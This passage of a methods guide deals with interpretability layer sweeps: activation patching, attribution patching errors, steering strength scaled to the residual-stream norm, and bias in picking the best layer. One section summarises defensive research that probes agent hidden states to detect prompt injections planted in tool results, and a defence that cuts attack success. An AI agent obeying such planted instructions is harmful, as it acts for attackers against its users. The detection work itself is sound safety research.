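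Something similar happens in the published data. Sentiment steering in LLaMA reaches 1.109 at layer 16, dips to 0.974 at layer 24 and rises to 1.135 at layer 28. A first pass at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the depth would select layer 16, and the second pass would stop at layer 23. The researcher would lose only 2% of the effect, but would report a mid-depth peak when the effect stays high to the end of the published sweep. Causal tracing is another likely case, because its effects peak at different depths for different tokens. Averaging over tokens before choosing a region would merge two peaks into one profile.

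It is safer to refine around every separate high point that could be the tallest peak. If the first pass might recover as little as 58% of a peak's height, any high point above 58% of the best result is worth refining. With a first spacing of 8, refining two regions takes 38 runs, less than half as many as a full sweep. The threshold depends on a guess about the narrowest peak worth finding, and it should be lower if the first pass is noisy.

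### Gradient estimates for every layer

For patching, gradients give a rough result at every layer for almost no extra cost. The method is called attribution patching, and it comes from Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, saves the activations, and then backpropagates the score M (for example, the logit difference) through the run that would receive the patch. This gives the gradient of M at every layer and token, which is how quickly the score would change if the residual stream there changed slightly. The estimated effect of a patch at layer l is

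effect(l) ≈ (h′(l) − h(l)) · ∂M/∂h(l)

where h is the stream in the run that would receive the patch and h′ is the stream in the other run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, put the cost at two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many places the researcher wants to score.

How much this saves depends on the sweep. Exact patching of 80 layers at one token position takes 80 forward passes per pair of prompts, which is often practical. Patching 30 token positions at each layer takes 2,400. Exact patching of every neuron individually is infeasible, since Chinchilla 70B, a large Google DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion neuron locations on a 1,024-token prompt.

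The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line all the way from h to h′. Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which this hides real effects:

- Attention can be saturated. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.998, because its score is 6 on a curve that flattens out towards 1. A patch that lowers the score to −2 would cut the weight to 0.12. The curve is nearly flat at 6, however, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02.
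- Effects can nearly cancel. If a component raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. An error of 11% in the second part is enough to make the estimate zero.

Recomputing the attention weights exactly reduces the saturation problem and takes less compute than two extra forward passes. Cancellation can be addressed by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer. Because of these repeated passes, it would be simpler to patch every layer exactly when sweeping at one token position.

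*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the residual stream seems to be a particularly bad place for attribution patching, and examines one suspected cause. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream vector before each block and discards its length, so the gradient vanishes if a patch mainly makes the vector longer or shorter. However, attribution patching gave very similar results in GPT-2 Small and in a version of the model without LayerNorm, so removing LayerNorm does little to make the estimates more accurate.

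More recent work suggests that the error comes from the entire network above the patch. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimates with exact patches for the five components with the largest true effects, mostly attention heads. The average error ran from 7% of the range of true effects for a number-comparison task in Gemma-2-2B to 69% for factual recall in the smaller Pythia-410M.

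The errors also vary with depth, which matters more for a layer sweep than their average size. Zhang and Wang studied a task in which Pythia-410M must identify which of two named people receives something. By their reliability score, the estimates were least trustworthy in layers 11 to 15 of 24, which contain the circuit for this task. They did not test whole-layer patches, but if those follow the same pattern, a gradient-based profile would be least accurate around its peak.

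The estimates can be too small or too large. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but only 27th by its estimated effect, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that estimates for connections between components were too large by a factor of about two on average, and only weakly related to the exact results (R² = 0.27).

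Zhang and Wang propose a correction that also accounts for the curvature of the score. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error on the two-people task from 20% to 8%, or to 4% when they applied it in five small steps. In Pythia-410M, a single step increased the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps reduced it only to 18%. In a layer sweep, it is easier to check any doubtful layer with one forward pass, which gives the exact answer.

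Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to find the highest-scoring places, then patching those exactly. This removes false positives, but a layer that the estimate wrongly puts near zero is never checked. They also patch random groups of the remaining places, to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. For a layer sweep, we think exact patches at every 5th layer or so would serve much the same purpose, because they show directly where the estimated profile is wrong and can reveal a broad peak that the gradients miss.

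### When the tools decide the layers

Researchers sometimes have little choice about which layers to sample. Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so most people use ones that someone else has released, and these may exist for only a few layers.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, ran into this problem twice. They asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards an unrelated concept. They counted how often a model interrupted itself, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", and then gave a better answer. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 3.8% of responses, and the other four models in fewer than 1%.

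The study aimed for a layer at about 60% of the model's depth. In Gemma-2-27B, which has 46 layers, that is about layer 28, but dictionaries existed only at layers 10, 22 and 34. The study ran every experiment at both 22 and 34, which are equally far from the target, and kept layer 22 because the model corrected itself more often there. A peak at layer 28 with w = 6 would not have shown up at either layer, so the low self-correction rate in this model is only weak evidence about the rate at other depths.

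For Llama-3.3-70B, the available dictionary came from layer 50 of 80. McKenzie and colleagues added its directions at layer 33 instead, because the results were clearer there. They suggest that steering earlier leaves the model more layers in which to correct the disturbance. They acknowledge that choosing a layer for its favourable results could introduce bias, although they chose the layer before running their main ablation experiments.

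A direction from layer 50 may also mean something different 17 layers earlier. One of their checks largely resolves this concern for the headline rate. They made new steering vectors from Wikipedia articles, using activations from the steering layer itself, and the self-correction rate was 3.6%.

The comparison between models is less reliable because Llama-3.3-70B was steered at 41% of its depth and the other models at 48 to 62%. If earlier steering does leave more room for correction, this favoured Llama-3.3-70B. But Gemma-2-27B, steered at 48%, corrected itself less than 1% of the time, so depth probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

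Newer releases have removed much of this constraint. The original *Gemma Scope* (2024) covered every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, but only selected layers of the 27B version. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced a successor that covers every layer of the Gemma 3 family. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) does the same for seven Qwen models.

| Model | Layers with a residual stream dictionary |
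|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | All |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 10, 22 and 34 of 46 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 50 of 80 (the dictionary used by McKenzie and colleagues) |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, with 16,000 or 256,000 features | All |
| Gemma 3, 27B, with 64,000 or 1 million features | 16, 31, 40 and 53 of 62 |
| Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All (24 to 64 layers, depending on the model) |

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides its widest dictionaries at only four depths, about 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the way through each model. Its crosscoders, which learn one set of features across several layers, use the same four depths. Its cross-layer transcoders, which model how the MLPs at different layers compute features from one another, cover all layers but exist only for the two smallest models. A researcher who needs a million features in the 27B model must therefore work with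 dictionaries 9 to 15 layers apart.

Even with a dictionary at every layer, a sweep is not automatic. The Qwen team trained a separate dictionary for each layer, so feature 500 at layer 20 has no particular connection to feature 500 at layer 21. To follow one concept through the model, the researcher has to find the matching feature at each layer, for example by comparing feature activations on texts with and without the concept. A dip in the resulting profile may mean that the model responds less at that layer, that the dictionary there is worse, or that the researcher picked a poor match. Layer numbering also differs, with McDougall and colleagues counting from 0 and the Qwen team from 1.

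When dictionaries exist at only a few layers, a researcher can sweep a mean difference vector, which needs no dictionary, across every layer and see whether the layers with dictionaries are near where its effect peaks. A dictionary feature could still have a different profile, but the sweep gives some information about the layers in between.

### How skipped layers change the look of a boundary

Sparse sampling also affects claims about where one range of layers ends and another begins. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports results for 25 evenly spaced layers, renumbered from 0 to 100. When the researchers compared these layers with one another, they found blocks with clear edges, but they note that skipping layers makes the edges look sharper than they are. In some models the change is more gradual, or there are smaller blocks inside the large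 ones.

Testing 25 layers leaves 24 gaps of about 4 points each. In a model with 100 layers, a change that takes four layers to complete could happen entirely inside one gap. The figure would then show two neighbouring rows that look quite different, without the stages in between. The gaps also limit how precisely the edge of a block can be located. If a block appears to start at 38 on this scale, the change could have happened anywhere between the previous tested layer, at about 33, and 38.

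Skipping layers can also have the opposite effect and make a sudden change look gradual, because a line plot joins the tested layers with straight lines. In Gemma, truthfulness steering falls from 0.381 at layer 24 to 0.046 at layer 27. If Sadeghi and Becker had tested only layers 24 and 36 in this part of the model, the same fall would look like a steady decline over 12 layers. Even from their finer sweep, we can't tell whether the drop happens at a single block or gradually over three. Testing layers 25 and 26 would settle this, and anyone claiming an abrupt change should test every layer in the range where it occurs.

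### Spacing for narrow and broad profiles

For a steering or patching sweep with no earlier results, we suggest starting with a spacing of about one sixteenth of the depth. This means testing every 2nd layer in a 32-layer model, every 3rd in a 48-layer model and every 5th in an 80-layer model. If the peak's width at half height is a fifth of the depth, like the narrower truthfulness peaks above, the best tested layer shows about 92% of the peak's height on average and 84% at worst. The researcher can then test every layer between the best one and its tested neighbours, and do the same around any other high-scoring layer that might be near a taller peak.

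If the largest effect in a sweep is more than about twice as large as the effects at the sampled layers on both sides, the peak is narrow compared with the spacing, and its measured height is not yet reliable. It makes sense to test the layers in between before comparing that effect with any other result. This is especially important when comparing models or concepts, because the sampled layers will fall at different distances from each peak.

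If neighbouring layers give similar results, as with sentiment steering in the upper half of LLaMA, a spacing of one eighth of the depth is enough. Additional runs are then more useful for testing more examples per layer than for testing more layers. When scores are this similar, which layer scores highest depends largely on noise, and testing more layers inflates the highest score further.

In either case, the write-up should list the layers tested along with the best one, so readers can tell how precisely the sweep located the peak. For example, if steering worked best at layer 21 in a sweep of layers 18, 21 and 24, and the profile has a single peak, that peak could be anywhere between 18 and 24.

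## Making intervention strength comparable across layers

A steering sweep that adds the same vector at each layer usually perturbs early layers more strongly than late ones, relative to the size of the residual stream, because the stream's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) usually grows with depth. A vector that is large relative to the stream at an early layer may hardly change it at a late one, so differences in effect across layers partly reflect this growth. Activation patching mostly avoids this problem because the activation it inserts comes from the same layer of another run and already has a norm typical of that layer.

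### Why the residual stream gets longer

Each block adds its output to the stream, so some growth is to be expected. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument. If the outputs are independent random vectors of length 1, their squared lengths add up, and after L outputs the expected squared length is

E‖h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L‖² = L

If each output added to the residual stream has about the same length and the outputs are roughly orthogonal, the stream's length grows with the square root of their number. A 32-layer model adds 64 outputs, counting attention and MLP separately, so its stream would be about 8 times as long after the last layer as after the first output. Real growth can be faster, because a later layer has to write a longer vector to change the stream as much as an early layer did. In GPT-2 XL, the norm rises by about 4.5% per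 layer, or roughly eightfold over its 48 layers.

Some designs prevent the residual stream's norm from growing with depth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the stream by the square root of the number of outputs added so far, which keeps the norm roughly constant except in some early layers, where it is quite small. Because designs differ, the norms are worth measuring in the model being studied, which takes one forward pass over a few hundred texts.

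### How a fixed strength can create a peak

Suppose the residual stream has a norm of 10 at an early layer, 40 at a middle layer and 160 at a late one, and a researcher adds a vector of norm 20 at each. The vector is twice as long as the stream at the early layer, half as long at the middle layer and an eighth as long at the late layer. If it is perpendicular to the stream, it turns the stream by 63, 27 and 7 degrees. The angle matters because the next block usually rescales its input, which removes most of the information about length and keeps the direction.

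Now suppose the model is equally steerable at all three layers, and steering always works best when the added vector is half as long as the stream. Such an optimum is realistic, since *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found that the response to strength had roughly one peak. Weak steering did too little, and strong steering risked impairing the model's ability to respond normally. The table gives the length of the added vector relative to the stream.

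| Layer | Norm of the stream | Vector of norm 5 | Vector of norm 20 | Vector of norm 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | **0.5** | 2 | 8 |
| Middle | 40 | 0.125 | **0.5** | 2 |
| Late | 160 | 0.03 | 0.125 | **0.5** |

The sweep peaks at the middle layer when the vector has norm 20, although nothing about that layer is special. In the same model, the peak is earlier with norm 5 and later with norm 80.

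### Three ways to set the strength

**Scaling by the local norm.** The researcher rescales the steering vector to a length of 1, calls it w, and adds it in proportion to the stream:

h → h + a‖h‖w

One method sets the length of the added vector to a fixed fraction, *a*, of the residual stream's length at each layer. It needs no extra data. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses this method with *a* from 0 to 1, on the grounds that *a* then has the same meaning at every layer and in every model.

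That is probably too optimistic. Sadeghi and Becker also scaled by the local norm, but used a standard strength ten times smaller in Gemma than in the other two models. They attribute this to Gemma's much larger norms, but scaling by the norm already corrects for that. Possibly, much of Gemma's norm comes from components that hardly differ between texts. A push one tenth the size of the total norm would then be very large compared with the part of the residual stream that carries information about the text.

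**Scaling by the natural difference.** Here the researcher adds the mean difference Δμ at its original length for that layer:

h → h + cΔμ

At c = 1, this moves an average example without the property to where the average example with it lies. What stays constant across layers is the size of the push relative to the gap between the two classes. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, steered this way with multipliers of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. They also give a coordinate for any activation x along the line between the class means:

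κ = 2(x − μ)·Δμ / ‖Δμ‖²

where μ is the midpoint between the means, so that the two classes average −1 and +1. Adding cΔμ raises κ by 2c. A multiplier of 10 therefore moves an average negative example from −1 to 19, far beyond the average positive one.

**Matching the side effect.** The researcher can instead choose a separate strength at each layer so that the side effect K on neutral text is the same everywhere. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, matched different directions this way at a single layer, searching for the strength that brought K to between 0.09 and 0.11. They never used the behaviour score in this search. For small pushes of length c they give the approximations

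K ≈ ½c² wᵀFw

change in score ≈ c w·∇s

where F, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in the stream, and ∇s is the gradient of the behaviour score. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of wᵀFw, and so can the same vector at two layers. Solving for the strength gives c ≈ √(2K / wᵀFw).

K grows with the square of the strength, so equalizing K between two layers means changing the strength by only the square root of their ratio. In Sadeghi and Becker's LLaMA sweep, K rose fifteenfold between layers 4 and 28, so a strength about 3.9 times lower at layer 28 would cancel the rise. The sentiment effect rose sixteenfold between the same layers. If the fifteenfold ratio holds for the sentiment vector and the effect is proportional to strength, the corrected rise would be about fourfold. On this rough estimate, the growing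 disturbance accounts for much of the rise in the sentiment effect but not all of it.

Even when side effects are equal, some of the behaviour change may not be specific to the concept. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, the steering vector raised the score by 4.23, and one in twenty random directions with the same K raised it by more than 2.35. Some layers may respond more strongly to steering in any direction, so testing a few random directions at each layer is a useful control.

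### The three methods can disagree

The following invented example uses the same norms as before and assumes that the effect is proportional to the length of the added vector.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the stream | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Distance between the class means | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Vector length that gives K = 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Effect per unit of length | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
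| **Effect at a tenth of the local norm** | 0.10 | 0.24 | **0.32** |
| **Effect at the natural difference** | 0.10 | **0.48** | 0.32 |
| **Effect at K = 0.1** | **0.30** | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Each method selects a different layer, and the right method depends on the goal. Someone who wants to change a behaviour with little damage should compare layers at strengths that cause equal side effects. Someone asking whether the model itself uses a difference at some layer should keep the intervention close to the size of the natural difference there. Scaling by the local norm is convenient for setting a range of strengths, but it is a weaker basis for ranking layers.

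### Layer and strength in CLaS-Bench

The dependence on strength also appears in real models. *CLaS-Bench* (January 2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and the relevance of the answers as judged by another model, so it is low if either is low. The steering vectors have length 1 before scaling, so the strength equals the length of the vector added.

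In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering with a mean difference vector at strength 1.0 scored above 80% at early layers. Later layers needed higher strengths, and strength 5.0 worked best around layer 20. Strong steering severely damaged the coherence of the answers at early layers but did little damage at late layers. A sweep at a single strength would therefore have favoured early layers at 1.0 and layer 20 at 5.0.

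*CLaS-Bench* suggests that later layers encode language more modularly, which would let researchers change the language without disturbing much else. The same pattern could also arise because the residual stream's norm grows with depth, so adding a vector of length 5 makes a smaller relative change in later layers. The benchmark does not scale intervention strength by the norm at each layer, so its results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

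A strength that is destructive at an early layer of one model can evidently be harmless at an early layer of another. In Aya-Expanse-8B, the best setting for the mean difference was layer 4 at strength 10, and the answers still scored 92% for relevance.

### Sweeping layer and strength together

The best strength depends on the layer, so a sweep needs several strengths at each layer, and the number of runs is the number of layers times the number of strengths. Hundia and colleagues tested 22 layers at 5 strengths, which is 110 runs per behaviour for each model. A full search over their five behaviours and three models takes 1,650 runs. At 5 strengths, sweeping all 80 layers of a larger model would take 400 runs per behaviour.

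Setting strengths relative to the local norm keeps this grid small. Doubling the strength from 0.05 to 0.8 of the norm takes 5 strengths. With fixed vector lengths and stream norms from 10 to 160, the same coverage takes 9 lengths, from 0.5 to 128, and many of those would be far too weak or too strong at any given layer. A researcher can also combine the grid with the coarse-to-fine approach. Testing 16 of 80 layers at 5 strengths takes 80 runs, and testing the 8 skipped layers around the best one at 3 strengths takes another 24, for a total of 104.

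Many studies reduce the number of tests further by choosing the layer and the strength one after the other. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers vision-language models towards asking for clarification or listing possible answers when a question is ambiguous, compared layers only at strengths of +1 and −1. It chose the layer with the largest difference between the two, then tuned the strength. The difference is a sensible measure because damage that affects the score equally in both directions cancels out. But this method can rule out a layer that needs a stronger intervention before testing it at a suitable strength. In *CLaS-Bench*, choosing the layer at strength 1.0 would have lowered Llama's performance by only a few points from the best setting's average of 84.5%, but it would have shifted the layer where steering appeared to work best by more than ten layers.

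*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) varies layer and strength together, but at only two layers taken from earlier work. It tests strengths 1 to 5 at each layer and, among settings with a coherence score of at least 75, keeps the one that expresses the trait most strongly. It then refines the strength in steps of 0.1. The search takes only about 20 settings, but it cannot find a better layer outside those two. The first stage also uses only five questions per setting, so noise could easily determine which of several similar settings is chosen.

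Testing a grid of layers and strengths matters most when the usable range is narrow. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that adding the same vector at every token could restore honesty or compassion at its best setting, but performance fell sharply after small changes in layer or strength. Methods that steered only tokens whose activations fell on the wrong side of a boundary worked over a wider range of settings.

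### Steering far beyond the natural scale

An intervention strength that works may be much larger than any change the model makes itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured this difference in Qwen2.5-7B, which turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B, which translated English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten worked examples followed by a new word. In a second version, they shuffled the answers among the examples so the examples no longer demonstrated the task.

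They then tried to restore the correct answer on the shuffled prompts by changing the residual stream at the last token. As a reference, they replaced the stream at a chosen layer and every later layer with its value from the correct prompt. This made both models prefer the correct answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives the other results as a share of the reference gain in log probability.

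| Change to the shuffled run | Qwen (block 7) | Llama (block 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation at all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct-prompt activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at its tuned strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at the length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The natural change is the distance between the residual stream in the correct and shuffled runs. Its median was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The successful steering vectors had norms of 210.80 and 20.22, about 77 and 26 times as large. The tuned multipliers, 15 and 10, do not reflect these ratios.

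The vectors also differed in specificity. In Llama, four other directions of the same length had little effect or made the answer worse. In Qwen, the steering vector for the other task scored 0.665, higher than the task's own vector, although a random direction scored only 0.175. A large intervention in Qwen can therefore produce the right answer without carrying much information about the task.

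These results are good evidence that a peak in a steering sweep does not by itself show where the model performs a computation. If blocks 7 and 8 had held all the task information the model needed, inserting the correct activation there should have had a large effect, but it did not.

Shih and colleagues also added steering vectors at the usual layer and subtracted them again later. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the model, around blocks 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. The early blocks had not produced a change that lasted without the vector, which had to stay in the residual stream for many more blocks to affect the answer. The best layer for adding a vector can therefore be well before the layers where it has its effect.

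These experiments cover one task and, in each model, one layer chosen because steering worked well there. They change activations only at the last token. After a one-layer patch, attention in later layers can still draw on the shuffled examples at earlier tokens, which may undo the patch. The information could also be spread over several tokens. So the results do not show that one-layer changes of natural size always fail. In GPT-2 XL, causal tracing recovered almost half of the lost probability by restoring a single layer.

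Shih and colleagues provide a counterexample themselves. They trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. At layer 12, they shifted the activation of one written state by the average difference between two states' activations. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. An edit of natural size at one layer therefore changed the state the model computed from. A steering peak is much better evidence about location if it persists at the natural scale, so a write-up should report the vector's length alongside the natural difference at that layer.

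### Recognising an unsuitable strength

When steering is too strong, the text becomes incoherent or repetitive. *CircuitSteer* (2026) screens for this with a normalised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. It treats values near zero as a sign of repetitive or collapsed text and values above 1.5 as a sign of incoherence. A check like this is necessary because the target score can stay high even when the text is poor. In *CLaS-Bench*, one method steered Llama at layer 4 with a strength of 5.0. When the target was Danish, 86% of the answers were in Danish, but their relevance score was only 10%. Studies that score only the next token are especially likely to miss this problem, because they produce no text to check.

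A flat profile can mean that the strength is too low everywhere, leaving only noise between layers, or so high that every layer reaches the maximum score or breaks the model's output. Repeating a few layers at a quarter and at four times the strength will usually show which. If the profile is flat near zero only at the natural scale, as it might well be in the two tasks above, the strength is not necessarily wrong. Perhaps no single layer is sufficient.

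The least obvious sign is a peak that moves when the strength changes. If the added vector has the same length at every layer and the peak moves to later layers as that length increases, growth in the residual stream's norm is a likely cause, and the researcher should repeat the sweep with strengths scaled to the local norm. The scaled sweep is also worth running at half and twice the chosen strength. The peak is reasonably secure if it stays within about one sampled layer at all three strengths. If it moves further, the researcher should report it with the strength that produced it.

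## Selecting and reporting the best layer without bias

A sweep that skips layers can miss a peak, but testing more layers makes the highest score depend more on luck. Each score comes from a limited number of examples, so it lies somewhat above or below the value that unlimited data would give. Picking the highest score favours layers whose errors happened to be positive.

### How much luck adds

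Suppose n layers are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error. The chance that no error exceeds x standard errors is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance for a single layer. The average size of the largest error follows from this formula.

| Settings tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 0.02 | Chance that at least one score passes a 5% test |
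|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.017 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.031 | 40% |
| 32 | 2.1 | 0.041 | 81% |
| 80 | 2.4 | 0.049 | 98% |
| 400 | 3.0 | 0.059 | nearly 100% |

(The last column counts a score as passing if it beats the true value by 1.64 standard errors, which a single score does 5% of the time.)

A probe with 80% accuracy has a standard error of two percentage points on 400 test examples. If every layer of a 32-layer model had a true accuracy of 80%, the best layer would still score about 84% on average. Reducing this spurious gain to one percentage point would take 16 times as many examples. The last row of the table corresponds to a search over 80 layers and five steering strengths.

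Real sweeps usually gain less than this, because the errors at different layers are correlated. Researchers normally test every layer on the same examples, and an unusually hard example tends to lower the score everywhere. Neighbouring layers also share most of the residual stream, so a probe at layer 15 reads nearly the same vector as a probe at layer 14. If the errors at any two layers have correlation ρ, the expected excess becomes

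excess = √(1 − ρ) × excess for independent errors

The shared part of the error moves all layers up or down together, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. With ρ = 0.9, the excess for 32 layers falls from 0.041 to 0.013. In practice, neighbouring layers are more correlated than distant ones, so no single ρ describes a sweep exactly. If 32 layers behaved like 8 independent ones, the excess would be about 1.4 standard errors, or 0.028. Steering sweeps that sample new text at each layer probably have less correlated errors than probing sweeps on stored activations, and therefore a larger excess.

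The bias also shrinks when one layer is clearly better than the rest. For two layers with independent errors, picking the higher score adds 0.56 standard errors on average if the layers are equal, but less than 0.01 if one is truly better by three standard errors. Luck therefore has the largest effect on a plateau, where layers perform about equally well and the choice of layer matters least. Even there, a researcher can mislead readers by reporting the lucky score as the layer's real performance, or by building an explanation on the layer's position.

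### Choosing the layer on separate data

It is better to choose the best layer on one set of data and measure its effect on another than to test fewer layers, which would reduce the bias but could miss the peak.

The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to fix the layer in advance. Sadeghi and Becker chose a relative depth of 0.44 before their main experiments and used the ten-depth sweep only as a check. For probing, the fixed layer's AUROC, averaged over their concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. Fixing the layer was riskier for steering. The fixed layer had the largest truthfulness effect in Qwen and Gemma, but in LLaMA its effect was 27% below the peak.

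One way to avoid bias is to choose the layer on one set of examples and measure its performance on another. Sadeghi and Becker did this when choosing a steering direction, and the same procedure works for layers. They picked the best direction on one held-out set, then required it to beat the mean-difference direction by at least 10% on a second set, with a 95% interval for the improvement that excluded zero. They computed the interval with a paired bootstrap, which redraws the test examples many times and compares both directions on each redraw.

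Fitting a direction or probe also requires training examples, so the full procedure uses three sets, one for fitting, one for choosing the layer and one for the reported score. When examples are scarce, cross-validation uses them more efficiently. The researcher splits the data into five parts, fits the direction or probe and chooses the layer using four of them, then scores that layer on the fifth. The researcher repeats this until each part has been held out once. The average score estimates how well the whole procedure works, even if different rounds choose different layers.

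### A best layer and a tested procedure

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) are careful about this distinction in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They studied language models that act as agents and use tools to read material such as emails and web pages, where an attacker can plant instructions. Their probes had to detect, just before the model responded, whether the latest tool result contained planted instructions.

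Dong and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. They tested each probe in 16 settings where the task environment, attack type and system prompt were all new. The best layer in each model reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979, and these layers ranged in depth from layer 2 of 32 to layer 92 of 93.

They chose these layers using the same 16 settings that produced the scores. They acknowledge this and describe the scores as the strongest signal in each model, not the performance of a tested selection procedure. For practical use, they recommend choosing the layer on a small, separate set of labelled examples and then keeping it fixed.

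How much this matters depends on the model. In Qwen3-8B the selection bias is probably small. The test set has about 31,000 decision points. If these were independent, the standard error would be about 0.0014, and luck would raise the best layer's score by at most about 0.003. Decision points from the same task are not independent, so the true values are higher. But layers 12, 18 and 24 scored between 0.966 and 0.972 in a related test, close to the best layer's 0.976, so even a poor choice of layer would have lowered the score only slightly. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average layer scored 0.718 in one comparison and the best scored 0.926, so a user with a poor selection procedure could get a score far below the published one.

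Training scores would be a poor basis for choosing the layer. Dong and colleagues compared six token positions in each of these two models, and in all 12 cases the layer with the highest training AUROC differed from the one with the highest AUROC in the new settings. In one case, these were layers 4 and 33 of 36, respectively. The training scores there varied little across layers, with an average of 0.970 and a maximum of 0.983, so they were little help in predicting which layer would transfer best. A selection set should therefore include kinds of attack that the probe was not trained on.

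Dong and colleagues later used the same layers in a defence that prompts the model to reason about planted instructions whenever the probe detects them. They tested it in the same two task environments they had used to choose the layers. In Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. It fell to 3.6% when they prompted the model regardless of the probe's score, so layer choice can explain very little of the improvement.

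### What to report

The most useful result to publish is the whole profile, with a confidence interval at every layer. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so one or two intervals in a 32-layer profile will miss on average. To cover all 32 true values at once with 95% confidence, the intervals need to extend about 3.2 standard errors to each side instead of 2.

Overlapping intervals do not show that two layers are equally good. If both layers were tested on the same examples, the standard error of the difference between their scores can be much smaller than that of either score. With a standard error of 0.02 at each layer and a correlation of 0.9 between the scores, the standard error of the difference is only 0.009. A paired bootstrap accounts for this correlation, so researchers can use it to list every layer that is statistically indistinguishable from the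 best one.

The bootstrap can also show how uncertain the location of the best layer is. The researcher selects the best layer again on each redraw and reports how often each layer is chosen. "Layer 14 was best in 40% of redraws, and one of layers 12 to 17 was best in 95%" is more informative than "the best layer was 14".

Readers also need the number of layers, strengths, directions and token positions tried, including those the researchers dropped. If the researchers chose the layer after seeing results, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge doing for Llama-3.3-70B, they should say so and identify which experiments they ran after choosing it.

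### When several layers tie

On an easy task, several layers can reach a perfect score, and the "best" layer then depends on how the software breaks ties. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small four-layer models to track the nesting depth of brackets. In every architecture, probes read the nesting depth with exactly 1.000 accuracy at two to four consecutive layers.

One of the architectures was Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that carries a running state from token to token. Jiang trained it four times from different random seeds. The best probing layer was layer 2 for two seeds and layer 3 for the other two. Removing the probe's direction at layer 2 reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12 to 14%, while removing it at layer 3 caused no loss. Averaging over the four seeds would make the trained models seem to differ a lot, when the difference comes from the layer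 where the direction was removed.

Jiang avoids this by taking the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the maximum. This rule is sensible for finding where a property first becomes readable, but it may not find the layer where an intervention has the largest effect. In Mamba-130M, a pretrained 24-layer model that Jiang fine-tuned on the same task, probe accuracy was highest at layer 23. Removing the probe's direction there reduced above-chance accuracy by less than 1%, compared with 46% at layer 19. Researchers can also separate tied layers by using harder examples or a score such as log loss, which still varies after accuracy reaches 100%.

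Small changes in the data can change which layer is chosen, even without exact ties. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tested this for a rule that selects the first layer after a region in which the model separates texts with a concept from texts without it. Henry split the 250 text pairs for each concept in half and applied the rule to each half. In seven models, the rule selected the same layer from both halves for only 6 to 14 of 17 concepts, even though the concept directions from the two halves were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

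### Random directions at the same layer

Random directions are as useful a control for removing a direction as for steering with one. Jiang removes a direction w of length 1 from the residual stream with

h′ = h − (h·w)w

and then does the same with random directions at the same layer.

A random direction may be a weak control, because removing it changes almost nothing if the activations hardly vary along it. Jiang therefore also selected random directions along which the activations varied as much as along the probe's direction, to within 20%. Across 32 experimental combinations, removing these matched directions never reduced above-chance accuracy by more than 0.4% on average, while removing the probe's direction in the bracket task reduced it by close to a third. The damage was therefore specific to the probe's direction and did not simply reflect how much variation Jiang had removed.

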